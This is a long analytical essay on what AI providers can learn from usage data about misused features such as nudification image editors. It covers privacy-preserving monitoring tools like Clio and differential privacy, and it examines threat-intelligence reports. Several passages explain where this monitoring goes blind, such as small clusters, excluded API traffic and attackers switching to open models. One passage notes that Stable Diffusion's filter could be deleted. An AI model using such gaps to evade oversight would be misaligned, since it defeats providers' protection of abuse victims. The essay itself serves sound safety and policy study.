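# What AI providers should do when usage data shows that a capability is mostly misused

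## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) services can see, at least in outline, what people do with them, and sometimes they find misuse. Suppose a company offers a photo editor that changes uploaded pictures according to typed instructions. Staff sample a month's requests and find that in most of them, users want a woman's clothes removed. The women appear to be classmates, colleagues and strangers who don't know about it. The remaining requests are for ordinary edits, such as removing a stain from a wedding dress or trying on a different coat, and a small swimwear shop uses the editor because it can't afford another photo shoot. The company could remove the editor, restrict it, filter the requests or do nothing. Each option has drawbacks, and they affect different people.

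### Terms

A *provider* is anyone who offers an AI capability to users and can change or remove it. Providers include the developer of a model (the trained system that produces the text or images), the maker of an app built on the model, and a website that hosts models for download. A *feature* is one capability as users encounter it, which the provider can change without shutting down the rest of the service. Similarly, a tool rental shop can stop renting out chainsaws, which it didn't build, and keep renting out its other tools.

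*Withdrawal* means removing a feature for everyone, temporarily or permanently. In September 2024, the messaging app Telegram removed "people nearby", which its founder, Pavel Durov, said had "issues with bots and scammers", but kept the rest of the app running (The Irish Times, *Telegram to remove ‘people nearby’ feature and improve moderation, says founder*, 2024). *Gating* keeps the feature but limits who can use it, by payment, identity check, age, profession or place, as a bar does when it asks for proof of age. *Displacement* is the part of a blocked activity that moves elsewhere instead of stopping. In 2018, Reddit banned a forum where members swapped celebrities' faces into pornography, and many of them moved to a dedicated site called MrDeepFakes (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026).

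*Misuse* is use that harms someone who has not consented to it, or that breaks the law or the provider's published rules. An explicit story about invented characters may break an app's rules without harming anyone, so a provider's count of rule violations isn't necessarily a count of harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, use a narrower definition, "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents and incompetence. They concede that the concept is political, because people disagree about what is harmful, and they stick to cases that most people would condemn. One such case is the photo editor's use for *nudification*, which means using AI to make a clothed person in a real image appear naked or nearly naked. The resulting images are a type of *non-consensual intimate imagery* (NCII), meaning sexual or intimate images of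 a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent.

The *misuse share* is the fraction of a feature's use that is misuse, and it means little unless we say what is being counted. Imagine that 100 of the photo editor's 1,000 users undress strangers and make 50 requests each, while the other 900 make two harmless requests each. Misusers are then 10% of users, but misuse is about 74% of requests. The share of harm would be different again, since a picture passed around a school does more damage than one nobody else sees. Email is an everyday example. M3AAWG (2014), an industry group that works against messaging abuse, found that between 87.1% and 90.2% of email was abusive from January 2012 to June 2014. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, put spam at 44.99% of email traffic in 2025. The difference doesn't measure an improvement, because M3AAWG reported what network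 operators saw and Kaspersky reported what its own telemetry detected.

A *base rate* is how common something is in a whole population. How far a provider can trust its misuse alarms depends on the base rate of misuse. Suppose a filter flags every harmful request and one in a hundred harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the filter raises about eleven flags per 1,000 requests, and ten of them are *false positives*, legitimate requests flagged as misuse. If 700 in 1,000 are harmful, it raises about 703 flags, and only three are false positives.

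### Three situations

Some tools are made to cause harm. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes nearly 200 "nudifying" programs, built on freely available face-swapping models, that let people with no technical skill make a fake nude within minutes. Ding and Suresh argue that most technical safeguards assume a malicious user is misusing a trustworthy tool, and that this assumption fails for software developed solely for a harmful purpose. DeepNude, one of the early programs, did not work on pictures of men because its training images showed only women. Measuring how much of such a program's use is misuse would be pointless, because it has almost no legitimate use to weigh against the harm. Anderljung and Hazell give DeepNude as an example of a capability that people should prefer did not exist.

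The other extreme is a general-purpose system whose misuse is rare but may be catastrophic. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a virus that escapes immunity might ask this in exactly the same words. Wybitul estimates that questions about pathogens make up 0.85% of a chatbot's queries, and malicious ones can only be part of that. Nobody would call such a chatbot mostly misused or close it over so small a share. Wybitul instead proposes that the system refuse ambiguous requests by default and open each category of knowledge to users who have verified their identity or credentials. An identity check, at under $2 a user, might be enough for moderate risks, and a biosafety certificate for high ones. The scheme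 was an untested outline when Wybitul published it, and it has an obvious weakness in countries that issue no such certificate.

A neutral feature whose actual use is mostly harmful falls between the purpose-built tool and the general-purpose system. The photo editor changes clothing because customers want that, and nobody designed it to undress people. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-known case of an image tool that users turned to this purpose. The provider of such a feature has something to lose whether it restricts the feature or leaves it alone, so it faces a real question about what to do with the usage data.

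The borders are not sharp, and a provider can move a case across them by choosing what to count. On the day Durov announced that Telegram was removing its "people nearby" feature, he also wrote that 99.999% of Telegram's users "have nothing to do with crime". The Irish Times reported both statements. The percentage is Durov's own, and he was then facing charges in France over crime on the app. Even if the figure were exactly right, the feature could still be full of scammers, because it covers all of Telegram's nearly one billion users. A company that wants to keep a bad feature will be tempted to quote the share of misuse across the whole service, and its critics will quote the share within the feature. The feature is the better unit for this decision because it is what the company would remove.

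American state laws already differ in a similar way. Ding and colleagues contrast Tennessee, whose law covers tools designed to produce such material, with Arkansas, where the attorney general can sue over image technology that people have used to produce it. An image editor that wasn't designed to produce such material but is often used for it could fall outside Tennessee's law and still be open to a lawsuit in Arkansas.

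### Who can act, and what they can see

So far "the company" has meant one firm with a full view of its users, but usually several firms stand between a model and a finished image, and they see very different things. Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind AI-generated NCII into eleven categories, including training data, apps, search engines and payment processors.

A *model developer* can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, or cut off a customer. How much it sees depends on the contract. Many customers are businesses that build their own products on the model, and some don't want the developer to keep their data. OpenAI keeps logs to detect abuse, but its developer documentation describes an arrangement called zero data retention that excludes customers' content from those logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some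 serious risks become visible only across many interactions, while the safeguards compatible with zero retention judged each interaction alone. The company was therefore testing automated checks across related requests that would tell its staff the type and severity of a problem without showing them the prompts. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, and OpenAI keeps those for manual review. Anthropic, a rival developer, was requiring data logs at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A developer that can't see the prompts may learn that a customer's app has a problem but be unable to tell whether the app is a lingerie retailer's or a nudifier.

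The *app maker* is better placed to detect misuse because it can see the uploaded photograph, the instruction, the result, and whether the same account uploads a picture of somebody else an hour later. It can also change the feature. It has the best evidence of any firm in the chain, but often also the most direct financial interest in not looking at it.

A *model host*, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, stores models that people download and run on their own machines. It sees file names, descriptions and download counts, but not how people use the models, so it must judge by signs of intent. For example, Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 downloadable "deepfake" variants of image models, most of them sexual. A host also cannot recall a file after someone downloads it. Safeguards inside a downloaded model are weak too. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could switch off the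 safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image model, by deleting a few lines of code.

App stores and payment companies offer no AI capability, so they are not providers, but they can put pressure on providers. An *app store* sees an app's description, downloads and revenue. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in pictures, with more than 705 million downloads between them, as Ding and colleagues report. Those downloads do not show how many people used that ability. A *payment company* sees a merchant and a stream of charges, but no pictures. Hosting and domain companies see even less of what users do, but they still have considerable power. MrDeepFakes shut down in May 2025 after a service provider, which it did not name, cut it off permanently.

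The providers that see the most of how people use a capability generally also have the most precise controls over that use. Providers further removed from users can mostly only keep or drop a business customer.

### Why a majority does not settle the matter

Roughly nine in ten emails were abusive around 2013, according to M3AAWG. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Email survived because the legitimate tenth was very valuable and because filters could block most of the spam. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam without filters. Email is an imperfect comparison, since no single company could have switched it off, but it still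 shows that majority misuse alone is not enough reason to withdraw a service.

Anthropic reaches the same conclusion in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its model, Claude, should behave. The document recommends imagining that 1,000 users have sent the same message and choosing the best single policy for all of them. If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, the model should answer, because most senders are probably curious or careful, and the information is easy to find and keeps people safe. Some tasks are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one user in a million could do harm with them. Others are acceptable even if most of the people asking mean ill, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high. Anthropic wrote this about single replies, but withdrawing a feature is also a policy for everyone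 who uses it, so the same reasoning applies.

Severity, then, can outweigh any percentage. A feature that mostly helps people write rude limericks about their friends may break a provider's rules all day long without justifying much more than a shrug. Nudification is different, because each output can injure a real person who never agreed to anything. The worth of the legitimate use matters as well, and here a headcount misleads, since a few people may depend on a feature that thousands of others merely enjoy. (Anderljung and Hazell combine number and severity in a formula.)

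Substitutes are harder to weigh because they reduce both the harm and the benefit of withdrawing a feature. If the swimwear shop can get its pictures from another editor, it loses little. But if the people undressing their classmates in photos can also switch editors, withdrawal prevents less abuse. The best feature to withdraw is one that honest users can easily replace and abusers can't. Anthropic treats free availability elsewhere as a reason to worry less about a request, but not as sufficient reason to fulfil it. It wants Claude to hesitate over step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases even if the user could find them online.

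### From data to action

A provider has five tasks: observe how people use the feature, count the misuse in a stated unit, weigh the harm against the legitimate use, choose a response, and check the result. Each can go wrong, as the example of a feature older and simpler than any AI tool shows.

Until April 2018, anyone could type a telephone number into Facebook's search box and find its owner's profile. Security researchers had warned that scammers could abuse the feature, and Facebook was already answering one of them in August 2015, according to the BBC's *Scammers abused Facebook phone number search*. The abuse was hard to count because the abusers took care to look like ordinary users. In remarks preserved in a copy of the BBC's report at News Sniffer, an archive of news pages, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that they cycled through hundreds of thousands of internet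 addresses and made only a few queries from each. Facebook's limits on the rate of searches therefore failed.

In *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*, Schroepfer (2018), the company's chief technology officer, described both the benefits and the harm of the search feature. He wrote that it was especially useful where many people share a name, and that it made up 7% of all searches in Bangladesh. But he also believed that scrapers could have collected the public profiles of most people on Facebook. He didn't say what share of use was misuse, and with harm on that scale he hardly needed to. Facebook disabled the feature for everyone, including users in Bangladesh. For years, it could have taken the milder step of letting users opt out of the search entirely, instead of only letting them hide their number from their profile.

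Schroepfer also announced changes to account recovery, the procedure for people who have lost their password, because scrapers had been entering telephone numbers there as well. If Facebook had closed only the search box, its search logs would have shown no scraping while the scraping continued through account recovery. The photo-editing company would face a harder version of this problem. If requests to undress people fall by half after it installs a filter, some users may have given up, others may have learned to word the request differently, and others may have gone to a competitor, which the company cannot see in its own data.

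## Learning what a feature is used for while protecting users' privacy

Staff at the photo-editing company learned what users wanted by sampling a month's requests. If staff review the sample manually, they have to open private pictures, including pictures of women whom someone is trying to digitally undress without consent, and they can check only a small fraction of the requests. To avoid this, some AI providers have built systems in which a model reads the conversations and employees see only totals and short descriptions.

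### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that much of the later work builds on or criticises. Anthropic built it to find patterns across millions of conversations with its chatbot without employees having to read them. Suppose the photo-editing company ran the same procedure, and one of its users had typed, "Anna starts at Hill Road School on Monday, can you brighten her photo?"

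Clio starts by extracting *facets*, which are attributes of a conversation. An ordinary program works out the simple ones, such as the number of turns. For others, such as what the user was asking for, a model is told to answer without including private details. The parent's request becomes something like "brighten a photograph of a child", which leaves out the name Anna and the school.

Next, software turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places summaries with similar meanings close together, and a standard algorithm called k-means sorts them into clusters, sometimes thousands of them. Clio then discards every cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. It checks accounts as well as conversations because one very busy user could fill a cluster alone. For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title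 and a short description, again without private details. Another model grades each description from 1 (it could identify a person or a small group) to 5 (it could identify nobody), and Clio removes those that contain private information. Analysts see the rest, arranged from broad categories down to narrow ones. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, which few providers could call too expensive.

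Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy by having Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, on topics chosen in advance. Clio put 94% of them in the right category out of 20, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also made the artificial conversations worse. A provider looking for misuse should still expect accuracy closer to 84%, since harmful subjects are the ones it cares about.

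The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations. About 10% contained information that could identify a person or a small group, and about 1.5% still did after the summary step. No final cluster description had a privacy score of 3 or below. A model also did this grading, so the result depends on a judge of the same kind as the system under test. On a separate set of 1,237 examples, however, that judge was right 98% of the time.

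Outsiders have since tested the protections. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three research groups studied Anthropic's users through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and saw only aggregate results. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify anyone in those results and failed, according to the *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (Anthropic, 2026). They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed, using invented medical chats on a local copy of Clio, that such layered protections can still leak private facts. Anthropic acknowledged this risk and was working to reduce it.

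### Discovering a use and counting it

Clusters are useful for finding uses nobody thought to look for, but they are a poor basis for estimating what share of use is misuse. Anthropic warned its research partners that the instructions for writing cluster descriptions slightly favour clear accounts of harmful behaviour, so ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". If a question forces the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will do so even when there is none. Two runs on the same data will also group it differently. To estimate how common something is, Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories, and using clusters only to see what each category contains.

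The photo editor's company could ask a classifier, "Does this request ask to remove a real person's clothes? Answer yes, no, or unclear." It could then count the answers, though it would still have to correct the count for the classifier's mistakes. If it asked "What is wrong with this request?" instead, the classifier would find fault even with the request about the stained wedding dress.

OpenAI sorted messages into fixed categories for *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest published study of ChatGPT. The study covered 1.5 million conversations, and no researcher read users' messages, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Deming, an economist and co-author, explained that the model GPT-5 labelled messages by topic, job task, the user's intent and satisfaction, and whether they concerned work. United Nations University's *What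 Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* describes a secure environment where researchers could run approved queries and get results only for groups of at least 100 users. About 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% did neither.

None of those labels marks harm. OpenAI has since published monthly figures under the name Signals, and the first version's documentation shows the same gap. Its classifier has a label for creating an image, but the published tables combine this with analysing images and with other media in one category, "Multimedia", so a birthday card and a fake nude would be counted together. A provider can therefore publish figures based on more than a million conversations and still not know how much of its image tool's use is misuse, because it never had the classifier label misuse. Privacy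 is a weak excuse for this omission. In its account of privacy risks, Anthropic treats an unflattering aggregate finding as a research result, not as a harm to users.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on models detecting information that might identify someone. *Differential privacy* instead provides a mathematical guarantee that a published result is almost as likely whether or not any one record was in the data.

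If a snoop knows that 40 people used the photo editor for swimwear pictures last week, once each, and wants to know whether a neighbour was the 41st, an exact count would reveal the answer. So the company adds a random whole number to the count before publishing it. That number is zero with probability 1/3, plus or minus one with probability 1/6 each, plus or minus two with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving at every step. The company then publishes "41" with probability 1/3 if the neighbour used the editor and 1/6 if not. No possible number is more than twice as likely in one case as in the other. A snoop who thought the chances were even before seeing "41" can then raise the estimated chance that the neighbour used the editor only to two in three.

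The noise makes the count very little less useful to the company. The published number is within two of the true count five times in six, and it doesn't matter to a manager whether 7,000 or 7,002 of 10,000 requests were to undress someone. But the same noise would make a true count of one or two nearly useless.

In the formal definition, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of outcomes E,

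Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. In the example, e^ε is 2, so ε is about 0.69. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit on the ratio fails, and it is zero in the example.

OpenAI set ε at 2 for the first version of Signals, with δ at one divided by the number of messages in the period. That allows a ratio of about 7.4, so in the worst case the snoop's chance could rise from 50% to about 88%. The guarantee covers one message at a time, so someone who sends hundreds has less protection. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) extends the series to September 2026.

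A table of counts is fairly easy to protect, but written summaries are harder. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) measured how much information is lost when such summaries carry a privacy guarantee. Their system, built at Google, adds noise to the clustering, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts. The model that writes each description sees only the most common keywords, never a conversation. With a loose guarantee, the system produced about 3,700 clusters and captured 72% of the topics found by a similar system without the guarantee. With a strict one, it produced about 300 clusters and captured 8%. Even the first modest tightening removed 11% of the clusters and 36% of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics were missing, so a provider using such a system could not tell whether abuse was among them.

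*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), also from Google, got better results than Urania by dropping the embeddings. A model lists keywords for each conversation, the system adds noise to each keyword's count and keeps only the keywords whose noisy count is above a cut-off, and the model proposes topics from those that remain. Stricter privacy settings make the list of topics coarser rather than jumbled, and the method's advantage over Urania was clearest under strict settings. At the extreme, no keyword passes the cut-off and the model proposes topics from its general knowledge, so the list may look sensible even though nothing in it came from the users.

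### What these methods miss

Minimum cluster sizes are meant to hide rare uses, but they can unintentionally hide a whole feature. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves an image tool, and all of those conversations are abusive. A sample of 250,000 conversations, roughly what Anthropic drew for each outside research group, would contain about 25 of them. If clusters need at least 50 conversations, the tool's abuse would not get its own cluster. It might appear under a vaguer heading, because Anthropic merges clusters that are too small. To avoid this, the company should sample only from conversations that use the feature. Anthropic did this in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It ran Clio on conversations that used this ability, and its safety staff used the results to refine their safeguards.

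Sampling within the feature finds common misuse, but not the single request that matters more than all the others. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is no use for finding a lone example of extreme misuse, and that it cannot establish a user's intentions or prove that a behaviour is absent. Consent is especially hard to judge with image tools, because a woman editing her own holiday photograph and a former boyfriend editing the same photograph may type identical instructions.

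The published studies also leave out some customers. The published Clio results cover only individual users on Anthropic's free and paid plans, and the 2026 research programme excluded business plans and the API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their own products. OpenAI's studies also cover consumer accounts. A nudification app that used a big developer's model through an API could therefore be missing from all the published usage studies. Anthropic does analyse some API traffic for internal safety work, but not traffic from trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data.

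A provider has no requests to summarise if an editing model runs entirely on a phone, or if the provider cannot decrypt what users send. Liu and colleagues suggest combining differential privacy with techniques such as federated learning, in which devices do the analysis and send back only results. That could help with on-device tools, provided the company built the reporting into the app and users left it switched on. It would not help with *open-weight* models, whose files anyone can download and run privately. Figures from a hosted chatbot are not a safe substitute, because different systems attract different users. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of chats with various models, they found a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content, and more testing of the models' limits than on Claude.

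### The case for acting on features instead of people

Despite these gaps, aggregate data can often show that a feature is mostly misused without showing who misuses it. A privacy argument for acting on the feature starts from this point and has four premises.

1. Whether to change or remove a feature depends on facts about its use as a whole: how much is harmful, how bad the harm is, and what the other users would lose.
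2. A provider can learn enough of those facts from aggregate results, without anyone learning what a particular user did.
3. Whether to punish a user depends on what that user did, so the provider has to single out an account and examine its activity.
4. Examining an identified person's private activity is a further intrusion, and it needs a reason specific to that person.

It follows that aggregate evidence may justify acting on a feature without justifying action against any of its users.

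Aggregate data is most likely to be enough for a provider's decision when a large majority of use is misuse. If the measured share is 70%, an error of a few percentage points will not change the conclusion that most use is misuse. Aggregate data is less likely to be enough when the decision depends on how severe the misuse is, because a cluster title gives little idea of what happened to the people in the pictures.

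The more contentious premise is that a provider needs a reason specific to a person before inspecting that person's pictures. If 70% of a feature's users are abusing it, a 70% chance of guilt might seem a decent reason to inspect any one user's pictures. But that reason applies equally to every user, so the provider would also be inspecting the pictures of the 30% who did nothing wrong. A provider may accept this where the harm is grave enough, but it should then admit that it is searching everyone and not present the percentage as evidence about each person.

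One objection to aggregate analysis is that it is itself an intrusion, because Clio's model has to read every sampled conversation before anything becomes an aggregate. Differential privacy does not change that. Liu and colleagues concede that their guarantee covers the published summaries but not the risks of collecting the data in one place. One reply is that a chatbot provider's computers must process a message anyway to answer it, and a further automated reading that ends in a count does not expose anyone to an employee's curiosity or an accusation. This seems right, but it depends on what happens to the logs. If the company would otherwise have deleted the pictures, keeping them for analysis creates a new risk of leaks. It could avoid most of that risk by having the classifier label each request on arrival and then deleting the picture. The argument for aggregate analysis depends only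 on the claim that counting intrudes less than investigating people does.

The other objection is that it would be unfair to remove the editor instead of investigating who misuses it. The swimwear shop would lose a tool it used honestly, while the people who used it to make fake nudes of their classmates would keep their accounts and their anonymity.

Scrutiny burdens innocent people as well. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and others who were discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Losing an editing tool usually harms someone less than being suspected of sexual abuse. A provider that acts on a feature can still investigate a user when it has a specific reason, such as a complaint from the woman in the picture. A rule that protected the account holder's privacy but not hers would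 be hard to defend.

These replies work best when misuse is widespread and the people responsible are hard to tell apart from other users. They are much weaker in the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 users made about 74% of the requests, all of them to undress strangers. Removing the editor would take the tool away from the other 900 users, even though the company could probably identify the 100 from the volume of their requests alone. Banning those 100 accounts might be fairer, unless the same people opened new ones. The privacy argument gives a provider a reason to consider acting on the feature first, but it does not show that doing so is always the lesser burden.

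### Data collected to improve a product

*Purpose limitation* is the data-protection principle that an organisation should use personal data only for purposes compatible with its original reason for collecting it. A company may violate this principle if it stores users' requests in order to improve its editor and then searches them for offenders.

Anthropic's Clio shows how easily one tool can be used both to study broad usage patterns and to investigate individual accounts. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* promises insights into broad patterns only, "never analyzing any specific individual or customer’s behavior". In safety investigations, however, Anthropic omits the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts, according to Tamkin and colleagues. Anthropic found a network of automated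 accounts producing search-engine spam this way, although none of the conversations broke its rules when read alone. Anthropic considers this use of Clio consistent with its terms and does not ban anyone automatically because of a cluster. Even so, a user who had read only the promise about broad patterns might be surprised that staff can trace results to accounts.

When a research study finds violations of Anthropic's rules, the company routinely passes the aggregate data to its Safeguards team, which enforces them. One of the 2026 studies used coding conversations from people who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. That agreement did not clearly cover enforcement, though the aggregate findings don't identify anyone.

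The privacy argument suggests drawing a line between improving a product and identifying its users. A company that learns from its logs that an image editor is mostly used to undress strangers, and then changes the editor, is improving its product in a fairly ordinary sense. Using the same logs to pick out users is a different purpose, and the company should have told people about it before they uploaded anything. But an aggregate finding can prompt the company to analyze the same stored conversations again with the privacy protections turned off. If the Safeguards team can order that second analysis whenever it likes, little in practice separates improving the product from policing its users. The separation is stronger if someone outside the team has to approve a written reason first, and if the company deletes conversations it collected only for research once the counting is done.

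## What threat-intelligence reports show and leave out

Providers sometimes publish *threat-intelligence reports* about malicious users they have found and how they responded. These reports contain some of the most detailed public evidence of how people misuse general-purpose AI, but very little evidence of whether a feature is mostly misused.

### From a lead to a published case

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a typical response. WhatsApp gave OpenAI a lead, and investigators traced it to a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Cambodia, whose users ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. OpenAI banned the accounts, shared *indicators* with other companies and the authorities, and published the case. Indicators are traces, such as web domains and network addresses, that help others recognise the same people. OpenAI estimated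 from the scammers' messages that they may have contacted hundreds of targets, but it could not verify the targets' losses. Some of the people typing the messages may have been trafficked.

Leads also come from a provider's own classifiers, journalists and rival companies. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one investigation began with a tip from OpenAI, and another began after a classifier blocked a request for help with a biology grant application.

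Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same people. One person in Bangladesh, for example, produced fake political news through 29 Claude accounts. Linking accounts and conversations matters because a single request often looks innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests to translate a text, modify code or build a website, which could come from a criminal or from anyone else. The company's investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour.

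### Cases chosen because they stand out

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven areas of harm are hacking, fraud, surveillance, covert influence campaigns, conventional weapons, dangerous biology and illicit distillation, which means secretly using a model's answers to train a rival model. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones.

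One reported case involved a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio told customers that they were talking to humans, but about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The evidence about this operation is strong because Anthropic could count the messages and read the studio's instructions never to admit that a persona was automated. But the instructions otherwise looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. A provider deciding whether to restrict AI companions would also want to know what fraction of such apps deceive their users, which can't be estimated from one case, however large.

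A model provider can see when someone uses its model to write propaganda, but it needs outside evidence to learn whether anybody read it. In Kenya, someone used Claude to write batches of 50 posts that praised a minister and were meant to look like spontaneous public opinion. The same person also used this method to advertise shops. Anthropic found no sign that the political posts had reached real people, and gave the campaign the lowest of six grades for public reach.

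A collection of striking cases can show what is possible but not what is common. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats Anthropic's statement that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations described. But Anthropic chose which cases to describe, and it was more likely to choose attacks that ran largely by themselves.

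OpenAI's reports from 2026 have the same limits. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, includes cases of romance scams and covert influence campaigns. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that in August the company banned Russian users who had hidden their location while promoting a dubious think tank. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russians had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, but that much of what it published seemed to be original work by local employees who didn't know who they were working for. It is therefore hard to say how much of the harm depended on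 ChatGPT.

Google and Microsoft also publish such reports. Anthropic mentions a 2026 Google tracker of distillation attempts and a July Microsoft report on a method of attacking hotel guests through the WiFi. Anthropic had seen suspected Russian spies use Claude in a campaign that relied on the same method. Each company sees a different part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that the people behind an operation may use several AI models. The dating studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies.

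### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) counts attackers' techniques instead of describing individual cases. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts in that period but didn't know enough about them to identify the users' techniques. The team summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of cyberattack techniques. This produced 13,873 observations.

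Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) had used AI to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network after breaking in. Those 54 had higher risk scores than average.

The risk score adds together how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still score above zero. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It also doesn't measure how much harm anyone suffered.

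The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the increase. They also conclude that more attackers are using AI. That may well be true, but it can't be inferred from a change in the mix of scores within a selected group.

### The missing denominator

Anthropic had banned every account in the study, so the 67.3% figure does not show what share of the people who use a capability misuse it. Similarly, if two thirds of the shoplifters a supermarket caught had taken razor blades, it would not follow that two thirds of the people who pick up razor blades are thieves. Measuring the rate of misuse would require counting legitimate users as well.

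A provider needs to know what share of users misuse the capability. For malware, the study reports at least 560 misusers but not the total number of users. The known malware writers would be 0.56% of the people who used Claude for programming that year if there were 100,000 such users, or 0.0056% if there were ten million, but the 67.3% figure would be the same in both cases.

The share among all the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse may also differ from 67.3%, because the sample excludes people who left little evidence. The share could be different again among those Anthropic didn't catch. If Anthropic's safeguards recognise malware more easily than intrusions, malware will look more common than it is.

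In its commentary *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that skilled attackers may avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using open-source models or other providers. The firm also takes an 8.6% fall in phishing (tricking people with fake messages) among the accounts as a sign that attackers have moved on to more serious uses. But the people who write phishing messages may instead have switched to another model, which would fit the firm's own warning.

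Even if reports gave total usage, the share that was misuse would depend on whether it was measured in accounts or requests. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba sent Claude nearly three million requests on their busiest day through a little over 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 850 requests per account. Such a campaign could be a negligible fraction of a large provider's users but a noticeable fraction of its requests. OpenAI linked over 15,000 accounts to a distillation campaign against ChatGPT, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026), but that number doesn't show how much of ChatGPT's traffic they produced.

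### Figures that compare good and bad use

A few published figures compare harmful and harmless use. The best known comes from *Scam operations* (2025), in which OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them. The company doesn't explain how it made this estimate or what it counted, though Jack Stubbs, one of its investigators, compared "interactions" in a talk that OpenAI summarised.

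If people use ChatGPT to identify scams three times as often as scammers use it for scams, scammers account for a quarter of all scam-related interactions. The estimate is "up to" three times, so their share could be higher. By the same estimate, their share of all ChatGPT use is far smaller. OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month. If that means three million times, scammers account for at least a million interactions a month. ChatGPT was then handling over 2.5 billion messages a day, so if each interaction were one message, about one message in 75,000 would be part of a scam.

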